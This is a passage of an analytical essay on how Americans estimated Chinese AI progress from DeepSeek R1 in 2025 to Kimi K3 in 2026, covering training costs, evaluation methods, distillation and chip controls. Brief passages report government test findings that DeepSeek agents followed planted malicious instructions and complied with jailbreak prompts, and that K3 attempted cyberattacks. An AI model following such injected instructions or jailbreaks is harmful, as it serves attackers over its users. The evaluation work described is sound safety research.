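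The evidence that one error led to the next is strongest for the 1960s, when McNamara cited the missile gap as a reason to expect lower numbers, and for Team B, whose members said they were responding to past underestimates. The surprise of 1949 may have made the estimators of the 1950s more afraid of guessing too low, but Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's boasts could have produced the bomber and missile gaps on their own.

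Wohlstetter's method was a better safeguard than discounting the estimates. If the forecasters of the 1960s had separately recorded how many new launchers they expected each year, they could have noticed much sooner that the Soviets kept building about three times as many. This would not have helped in 1949, when there was no earlier Soviet bomb to check a forecast against. Analysts then would have done better to ask why 30 tons of pure calcium a month was being shipped to a country thought to have so little uranium.

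## The reaction to DeepSeek in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed about as well as o1, the leading reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. Many Americans had believed that China was years behind, and they were shocked to find that they had underestimated a rival, as they had been after the Soviet atomic bomb test in 1949. Within about a week, many people had come to believe, also wrongly, that DeepSeek had matched American companies for a tiny fraction of what those companies spent.

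### What Americans believed before R1

In 2023 there was good evidence that China was well behind. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023), in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, reported that Chinese researchers put their country's large language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They also found that some Chinese models had better reputations than they deserved. Forbes had praised WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from Beijing, for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. But WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count, and a larger model is not necessarily a better one. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding said that Chinese laboratories had taken about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3.

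Toner, Xiao and Ding cited the bomber gap and the missile gap as a warning, and argued that a similar anxiety about China should not decide how the United States regulated AI. McNamara had similarly cited the missile gap in 1964 as a reason to doubt high figures. Toner, Xiao and Ding had better evidence than McNamara because they could compare finished models, but their estimate was badly out of date by January 2025.

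Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, changed his mind about the American lead in AI before R1 appeared. In May 2024 he put the United States two to three years ahead of China, according to Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that in November he told a Harvard audience the United States was falling behind. He had expected American limits on chip exports to hold China back, but Chinese companies seemed to have assembled enough chips anyway. He was more careful in a Bloomberg interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, saying that Chinese models such as Qwen had caught up or were very close behind. If he meant what the Crimson reported, his estimate had moved by more than two years in six months, which was probably too far.

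Most observers had not updated their views at all. American Affairs attributes the surprise at DeepSeek to the beliefs that China could not make breakthroughs without the best chips and that its companies could copy but not innovate.

### What DeepSeek had built

The more important model had come out a month earlier and attracted much less attention. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) described V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that used only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called a *mixture of experts*, saves a great deal of computing by sending each token to only a few specialised parts of the model. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

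DeepSeek then made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December. DeepSeek's *capability lag*, the time between its model's release and the earlier release of a rival model that performed equally well, was therefore about four months measured from the preview and less than two measured from the full version. This was far shorter than two or three years, but it probably made DeepSeek look closer than it was. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this kind of reinforcement learning was new, so even a small amount of spending on it brought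 large gains. For a short time, any company with a good enough starting model could produce a good reasoning model. Amodei expected this to end once companies spent much more on the method.

### Where the 5.576 million dollars came from

The cost figure that caused most of the excitement comes from the V3 report. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

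| Stage of training V3 | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The hours are consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek needed 180,000 chip-hours for each trillion tokens and trained on 14.8 trillion, which gives 2,664,000 chip-hours. Its 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips could do that in about 54 days. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the total against general formulas for the computing that training requires, which predicted about 2.5 million hours, and concluded that DeepSeek's model fit the usual relation between computing and model size. The check relies on DeepSeek's description of its own model, and Amodei noted that outsiders could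 verify the size of V3 but not the amount of text used to train it. Even so, there is no good reason to think DeepSeek invented the figure.

The figure covers much less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek stated in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and the experiments on designs and data before the final run. Because it is based on an hourly rent for chips, it also leaves out the researchers' salaries. It does not include R1 either. In the final tuning, DeepSeek used *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of an R1-series model. The 5,000 hours do not appear to include the work of making that other model.

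People left out these limits when they repeated the number. On 29 January, The Spectator Australia's *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher* (2025) applied the figure to R1, which had supposedly cost "a mere $6 million", while OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on comparable models. Amodei was answering a stronger claim, that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. That claim compares one training run with the budgets of whole companies. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion, roughly 180 times the cost of the V3 run. He cautioned that outsiders could not be certain of the report.

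Bank of America called DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost claim "misleading" because it omitted research costs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is unfair, because DeepSeek had stated the omission on the same page as the figure. In September 2025, after the panic had passed, *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of the field, still compared the $5.6 million with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4, without mentioning what DeepSeek had excluded.

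The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't account for the 21 months between its release in March 2023 and V3's, when the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling quickly. If that cost fell by a factor of four each year, which is Amodei's guess, a model as good as GPT-4 would have cost about one-eleventh as much to train by December 2024, or between $4 million and $9 million. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was still somewhat ahead of the trend by this comparison, but not by a factor of ten.

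### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

Amodei made a similar calculation with Anthropic's own model, in an essay published two days after the fall in technology shares:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year.
2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should now cost a third or a quarter as much.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount equal to about a twofold difference in training cost.
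4. A model as good as V3 should therefore cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet had.

Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million. Amodei would not give an exact cost for Sonnet, only "a few $10M's", so V3 was at best about as cheap as the trend predicted. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older "for a good deal less cost". He also thought it significant that, for the first time, a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

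Amodei had a strong interest in this conclusion. DeepSeek was a competitor, and a few weeks earlier he had argued for stricter controls on chip exports to China. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* treated the essay mainly as an argument for those controls, and Amodei said this was its purpose. The controls would have looked useless if DeepSeek had overtaken American companies cheaply, and unnecessary if it had been far behind. He placed DeepSeek between those extremes, partly on the basis of figures that only Anthropic could check.

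Amodei's calculation is sensitive to his assumptions. DeepSeek claimed that V3 was about equal to Sonnet, not worse. If so, the expected saving is only fourfold, and V3 was ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million, which it probably did. Amodei would reply that Sonnet was much better at real programming, and DeepSeek acknowledges a small deficit on engineering tasks in its report. The fourfold rate is also a guess. Amodei's former team at OpenAI estimated in a 2020 paper that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, a model like V3 should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet, and it probably cost less than that. Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, and the 2020 figure excluded hardware improvements.

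*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a comparison more favourable to DeepSeek. The American company Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as V3 needed. Meta used better chips for comparable or worse performance, and its model was only five months older. Nearly all of the difference in chip-hours comes from the design, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, about 11 times as many as V3. V3 looks remarkable beside Meta's model, but it may have been less so beside models from companies that kept their designs secret.

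The same paper argues that V3 shows export controls cannot fully stop a country from building models near the frontier. That seems right, but the paper also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His comment supports Amodei's view that the controls were slowing DeepSeek down.

Amodei was probably too dismissive of R1, which he considered much less interesting than V3 because it repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He did not discuss R1-Zero, arguably the most original part of the release, which learned to solve problems through reinforcement learning alone, without being shown worked examples of reasoning. But R1-Zero has little bearing on the cost of V3, which plausible estimates place between slightly behind the trend and a few times ahead of it, far short of a saving of a hundredfold or more.

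### What the government's testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published its own comparison on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The main findings were:

- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.
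- One American model cost 35 per cent less to use than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.
- With a common trick for getting round safeguards, that model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's tests support his claim that American models were better, but "far behind" is his own interpretation, since CAISI did not express the difference in months. A lead of a fifth on some tasks could amount to less than a year because the field moves so quickly. CAISI was also not disinterested, since it is part of Lutnick's department and he wanted Americans to avoid foreign AI.

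The cost finding covers the price of using a model, so it does not test DeepSeek's figure for training, but it weakens the popular belief that DeepSeek's models were unusually cheap. Even so, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

### Markets and Washington

Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent on 27 January. Investors apparently reasoned that if a good model cost so little, companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. Amodei found the fall "baffling", because in his experience companies respond to cheaper training by spending the same money on better models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise said that day that computing power was more important than ever, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). The investors' mistake, if it was one, did not encourage haste. If they had continued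 to think this way, American companies would have found it harder to raise money for data centres.

Many politicians and business commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because no American satellite preceded Sputnik, while R1 repeated something OpenAI had done a few months before. The Soviet atomic bomb is a closer match, since it too repeated an American success. Some Americans also suspected DeepSeek of taking a short cut, and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied only that Chinese companies were constantly trying to do so, and Amodei took no position.

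The officials' estimates were fairly moderate. Trump called R1 a "wakeup call" for American industry but also a "positive development". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the Chinese were trying to get "a leg up on us". In Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, somewhat shorter than Amodei's estimate. Some of the press went further. Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* said DeepSeek had been outperforming companies such as OpenAI.

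Sacks also used R1 to justify a decision about safety. In 2023 President Biden had ordered some AI developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, within hours of returning to office. A week later Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke it, because it had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. R1 cannot have been the reason for the revocation, since it came out the same day and the alarm about it came a week later.

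Other demands for speed predated R1. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale AI, wrote that DeepSeek was a wake-up call and that the United States must "race faster", but added that it did not change the strategy. He had already told Americans in May 2023, when Chinese models were still years behind, that they had to move fastest. The administration's $100 billion plan for data centres, which Sacks defended after R1, was announced on 21 January, a day after R1's release and too soon to have been planned in response.

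Some of the new proposals targeted China and would not have sped up American companies. Semafor reported that Senator Josh Hawley called for prison terms for Americans who used Chinese open-source models. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) expected the White House to keep its controls on the most powerful chips, particularly since DeepSeek had admitted that chips were its main bottleneck.

DeepSeek's closeness remained a political argument after the panic had passed. In June 2025 Congress was considering a plan to withhold broadband money from states that enforced AI regulation over the next ten years. CIO Dive reported that Sacks warned against regulation at the time, and called it a "fallacy" that the United States was far enough ahead to do as it liked. He was right that the lead had shrunk, but whether a lead of three to six months is too short to allow regulation depends on how much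 a particular rule would slow companies down. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the plan.

### Altman's promise to bring releases forward

Altman's response comes closest to an admission of haste. On 27 January he praised R1, promised much better models and added that "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later. The timing suggests that DeepSeek hurried the release.

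The earlier dates make this doubtful. In December, when OpenAI first showed the model and invited outside researchers to test its safety, it planned to launch around the end of January, according to Quartz. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman thanked the outside safety testers and wrote that the version was final and would ship in about "a couple of weeks" (post reproduced in Windows Central, 2025). OpenAI (2025) announced the release on 31 January, two weeks later. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* records two more posts from before the market fell, on 23 and 26 January, in which Altman explained who would get access.

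WIRED nevertheless reported that OpenAI had moved the date forward because of R1, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025). *Reasoning in High Gear* notes that OpenAI maintained it had kept to its original schedule. Both accounts could be nearly true, since "a couple of weeks" is imprecise and OpenAI may have planned an early February release and then chosen an earlier day. But if the phrase meant three weeks at most, DeepSeek brought the release forward by no more than about a week.

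There is no sign that o3-mini lost any safety testing as a result. The outside testers had finished their work before R1 came out, and OpenAI's published safety report describes tests for forbidden content, false statements and dangerous capabilities. o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated a "medium" risk for autonomous misuse, so an extra week of checks might have had some value, but nobody has shown that OpenAI had planned one.

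Altman had promised "some releases" without naming them. OpenAI launched a research tool called deep research a few days after o3-mini, and may have hurried that instead. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI had not given a public date for the tool beforehand.

R1 did change Altman's view of the competition. In a Q&A soon afterwards, quoted in Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, he said he expected OpenAI to keep "less of a lead" than in previous years. He also said the company had been on the wrong side of history over open-source models. By September OpenAI had its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, which was among those CAISI tested.

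### How much of the haste came from a mistake

The overestimate of DeepSeek was mainly about cost, and the people who ran American AI programmes do not seem to have believed the extreme version. Amodei argued against it within days. Altman was impressed by the price but concluded that OpenAI needed more computing power, and Sacks still wanted more data centres. Investors acted most visibly on the cost figure, by selling shares.

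Any haste R1 caused inside the companies is better explained by DeepSeek's real progress than by the overestimate of it. A Chinese laboratory had come within months of the best American models, and a well-informed rival would have had reason to speed up. Blaming the overestimate would require evidence of a decision that someone would have made differently had they known what the $5.576 million figure left out. No such decision is on record, although companies do not publish their internal schedules and may have changed them without leaving a trace.

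The only safeguard that was identifiably lost, the duty to share test results, ended before the alarm over DeepSeek began. DeepSeek's main effect on safety was probably to make such rules harder to bring back, because their opponents could now point to a capable Chinese rival. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks was still making that argument in July 2026, about a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3.

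## Measuring the distance between American and Chinese models in 2026

By 2026, people who followed Chinese AI were arguing mainly about how many months it trailed American AI. In April, different calculations put the same Chinese model about two, three to six, or eight months behind the best American ones. In July a headline said China had erased the American lead, and in November reporters described a lag of up to nine months. Unlike the services that had disagreed about Soviet missiles, the testers of 2026 could examine the models they were comparing, so they disagreed mainly about which abilities to measure.

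### Three figures for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, in late April 2026. According to CAISI (2026), V4 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. In CAISI's own tests, V4 did about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

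In its technical paper, DeepSeek put its lag at roughly three to six months, not two, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). Companies rarely understate their own products, so this is good evidence that the lag was at least three months.

The difference between two months and eight came from the choice of tests. These are some of CAISI's results, as the percentage of tasks each model solved:

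| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

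V4 was close to the American models on the first three tests and far behind on the others. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it, and the puzzle tasks are also private, so developers could not easily have trained on either. One explanation is that DeepSeek, like many companies, had tuned its model to well-known tests. But the private tests were also harder, and a better model can gain a larger lead on a harder test. The results do not show how much each factor contributed.

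### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI borrowed its method from the people who design school examinations. The method, called item response theory, estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from a record of who answered what. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions:

1. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, both unknown at the start.
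2. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).
3. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
4. CAISI plots the abilities against release dates and draws one trend line for American models and one for Chinese models. The lag is the time between the two lines at the same level of ability.

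The lines for V4 were based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

On CAISI's ability scale, a 400-point increase means ten times the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

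Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were probably between 11 and 18 times as good as V4's. American models took about eight months to climb from roughly V4's level to GPT-5.5's, gaining nearly 60 points a month, so a 28-point error changes the estimated lag by only about two weeks. Using DeepSeek's tests instead of CAISI's changes it by six months, so the published margins of error leave out most of the uncertainty about the lag.

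The estimated lag also depends on the choice of fields. V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics contests, so on mathematics alone it would have been no more than about two months behind. In hacking, it did only as well as GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model. A single number for ability cannot show this unevenness. CAISI's equal weighting of fields is reasonable, but different weights would have given a different lag.

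### How three per cent can be eight months

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure is compatible with a lag of several months.

Even a much better model can score only slightly higher on an easy test. Where V4 solves 98 per cent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 can lead by at most two percentage points. The same difference in ability produces a larger gap on harder tasks. At fourteen times the odds of success, GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 99 per cent of the time when V4 solves it 90 per cent of the time, a difference of nine points. When V4 solves a task only 5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 43 per cent of the time.

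An average over a whole benchmark also hides some of the difference, because it mixes tasks that are easy for both models with tasks that neither can do. On PortBench, the averages are 78 and 44 per cent, so the higher-scoring model's odds of success are only about four and a half times the other's, much less than fourteen times.

Percentages and months are also useful to different readers. A business choosing a model for routine work may not care about a difference of 3 per cent. A government worried about the hardest tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network, needs to know how soon a rival could do them.

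### Kimi K3 and the "erased" lead

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released Kimi K3, an even larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios responded with *China just erased America's AI lead*, which relied mainly on two rankings by Arena, a website that compares models by asking people which answer they prefer. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. In Arena's general ranking it beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best model until June, and cost 40 per cent less.

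Axios was more careful in the article than in its headline. It wrote that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier "just weeks ago", and that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer ones. But it also warned that tougher safety rules could slow American companies "just as China accelerates". Readers who believed the headline would have had a stronger reason to oppose such rules than the evidence supported.

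Within about a day of K3's release, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated its lag in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by finding the American models ranked just above and just below it and counting the months since their release. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the company Artificial Analysis. On the index of Epoch AI, a research group that uses a method similar to CAISI's, K3 fell between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

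scaling01 trusted Epoch's index more, because Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its weight to agents and short coding problems and ignores how hard each benchmark is. That is a fair criticism, but the Epoch score was preliminary and scaling01 calculated it from only about ten benchmarks. Moonshot's own comparison had similar weaknesses. It covered 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of them. It included no tests of hacking and little serious mathematics. In Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind an American model seven months older.

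On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, published a joint test with the Americans, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It had two parts:

- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites, and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. K3 scored 32 per cent. It never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
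- **The Last Ones** is a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

The difference is too large to be chance. If K3 could complete even one in ten such exploits, it would have had about a 1 per cent chance of failing all 41 (0.9⁴¹ is 0.013). But the testers called their results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score was based on ExploitBench alone.

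The test covered only hacking, so it could not refute what Arena had found about websites or general questions, and K3 may well have been as good as the best American models at those. But it did show that the headline was wrong if read to mean that China had caught up in everything.

The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers could not use those abilities, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 may therefore have been more useful to a criminal than a stronger American model. Moonshot seems to have recognized this risk. According to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), it deliberately limited the ability of K3's successor to carry out cyberattacks.

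UK AISI had also estimated the lag in hacking before K3. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises its analysis in his newsletter (*Import AI 465*). On 70 tests of narrow skills, recent open-weight models did about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The open models were somewhat further behind on longer attacks. So Axios was right that China was catching up in hacking, but wrong about the size of the gap.

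### The charge that Chinese companies copied

American companies explained the speed of Chinese progress by accusing Chinese competitors of distilling their models on a huge scale. According to Asia Times, OpenAI told a congressional committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. The White House made a similar accusation in April, the day before V4 came out.

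Some of these numbers grew as others repeated them. In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Michael Horowitz attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek alone, although Anthropic's count covered three companies. In September, Anthropic linked a new total of nearly 200 million exchanges to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, another Beijing company (The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026)). The two totals cover different companies, and Anthropic may have become better at detection, so they do not show that copying grew twelvefold.

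The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a model learned from them. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, offers more indirect evidence. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable 5. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking. That would explain why K3 did well on general tests but badly on ExploitBench.

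The explanation is plausible, but the same pattern appeared before Fable 5 was released. In late 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. It slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest but solved only 40 per cent of the tasks in a hacking benchmark, against GPT-5's 73.5 per cent. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 in a short final stage of training, but could hardly have used it to build the whole model. Clark suspected instead that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of other skills.

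In October, the American technology publication The Information reported that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, according to the Thai news site RYT9. In November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the company who said the new safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot's search for substitutes is better evidence of distillation's value than any count of exchanges, because a company would not look for substitutes if distillation were useless.

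### Sanctions, bans and chips

Most of the proposed responses targeted the companies. Jessica Brandt, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested financial sanctions on firms that distil American models. She also suggested putting these firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would make chip sellers and cloud providers wary of doing business with them.

After K3, the discussion also turned to restricting the models themselves, as Senator Hawley had proposed in 2025. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads. Axios noted that restrictions might protect American companies at home while giving up customers abroad. A ban on use would also do little to reduce Chinese capability. It could keep Chinese models out of American offices and perhaps cost their makers some income, but nobody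 can recall weights already downloaded around the world.

In July, Anthropic argued that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic was right that its models were a target, but it also wanted stricter chip controls, which would restrict companies it competes with.

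Chinese companies had been avoiding the ban on importing American chips by renting them in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres outside the United States to have a licence if they give Chinese customers more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of the same generation to train V3 in 2024, so the limit is low for training a frontier model.

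### The lag in December 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. On the Progress Index, a new measure, it reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026)). It scored 46 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. Amazon, an American company, took 177 days to reach the level of Claude Fable 5 with its open-weight model Ergo. The lag is therefore partly between countries and partly between the two or three leading companies and everyone else, including other American companies.

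The "nine months" in the November headlines was a conditional forecast. Ahmed (2026) wrote in the headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". According to The News International, researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that they were three to six months behind, and that this could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, traces the estimate to The Information's article *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

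The nine-month lag was an estimate by DeepSeek's own staff of where they would stand without distillation, not a measurement. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta suggests that a complete cut-off will be hard to achieve. DeepSeek's researchers put the present lag at three to six months, so they expected the loss of distillation to add another three to six. Adding the same loss to CAISI's eight months would give a lag of 11 to 14 months, so the closeness of the eight- and nine-month figures doesn't mean that little would change.

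| Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | About 2 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, in DeepSeek's paper | 3–6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, tested by CAISI | About 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek's researchers, on their own position | 3–6 |
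| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the Progress Index | About 3 |

Recorded Future (2025), a security company, had also put the lag at three to six months in May 2025, using public leaderboards. Because the estimates used different methods, their agreement does not prove that the lag stayed the same for a year and a half. But it does not support claims that China erased the lead in July 2026 or that its companies had fallen far behind by November.

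Part of the apparent change in the gap comes from the timing of releases. The lag is usually shortest on the day the trailing side releases a new model, and it grows until that side's next release. K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September without becoming any worse, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division had released new models (ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026)).

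The next Chinese releases will probably take longer. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), safeguards against distillation had delayed it, and the new rule on chips could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. The sources are unnamed, and some may have wanted to show that the American measures were hurting, or to explain a late product. If they are right, estimates of the gap based on the spring and summer of 2026 will soon be too low.

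### How far to trust CAISI

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it may be tempted to make China look slow. It also scores Chinese models on how often they repeat the Communist Party's positions. That score reflects what the US government wants to know and is unrelated to how capable the models are.

But the evidence that the figure is biased is weak. CAISI chose its benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding Washington would not have welcomed. In September 2025, CAISI had stressed that an American model was cheaper.

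Others with different interests reached similar conclusions. UK AISI placed V4's hacking skills between those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then about eight and five months old. DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng said in July that China was six to 18 months behind (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He blamed a shortage of computing power, so he may have been arguing for more chips, but he had little reason to flatter the Americans.

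A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's private tests. The secrecy keeps developers from training on the tasks, but critics have to take some of the results on trust, as Congress once had to with the U-2 photographs. Eight months is a reasonable estimate of V4's lag on CAISI's mixture of skills. It is probably too long for mathematics, and it should not be quoted for a later model such as K3.1 Pro.

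### What a lag in months leaves out

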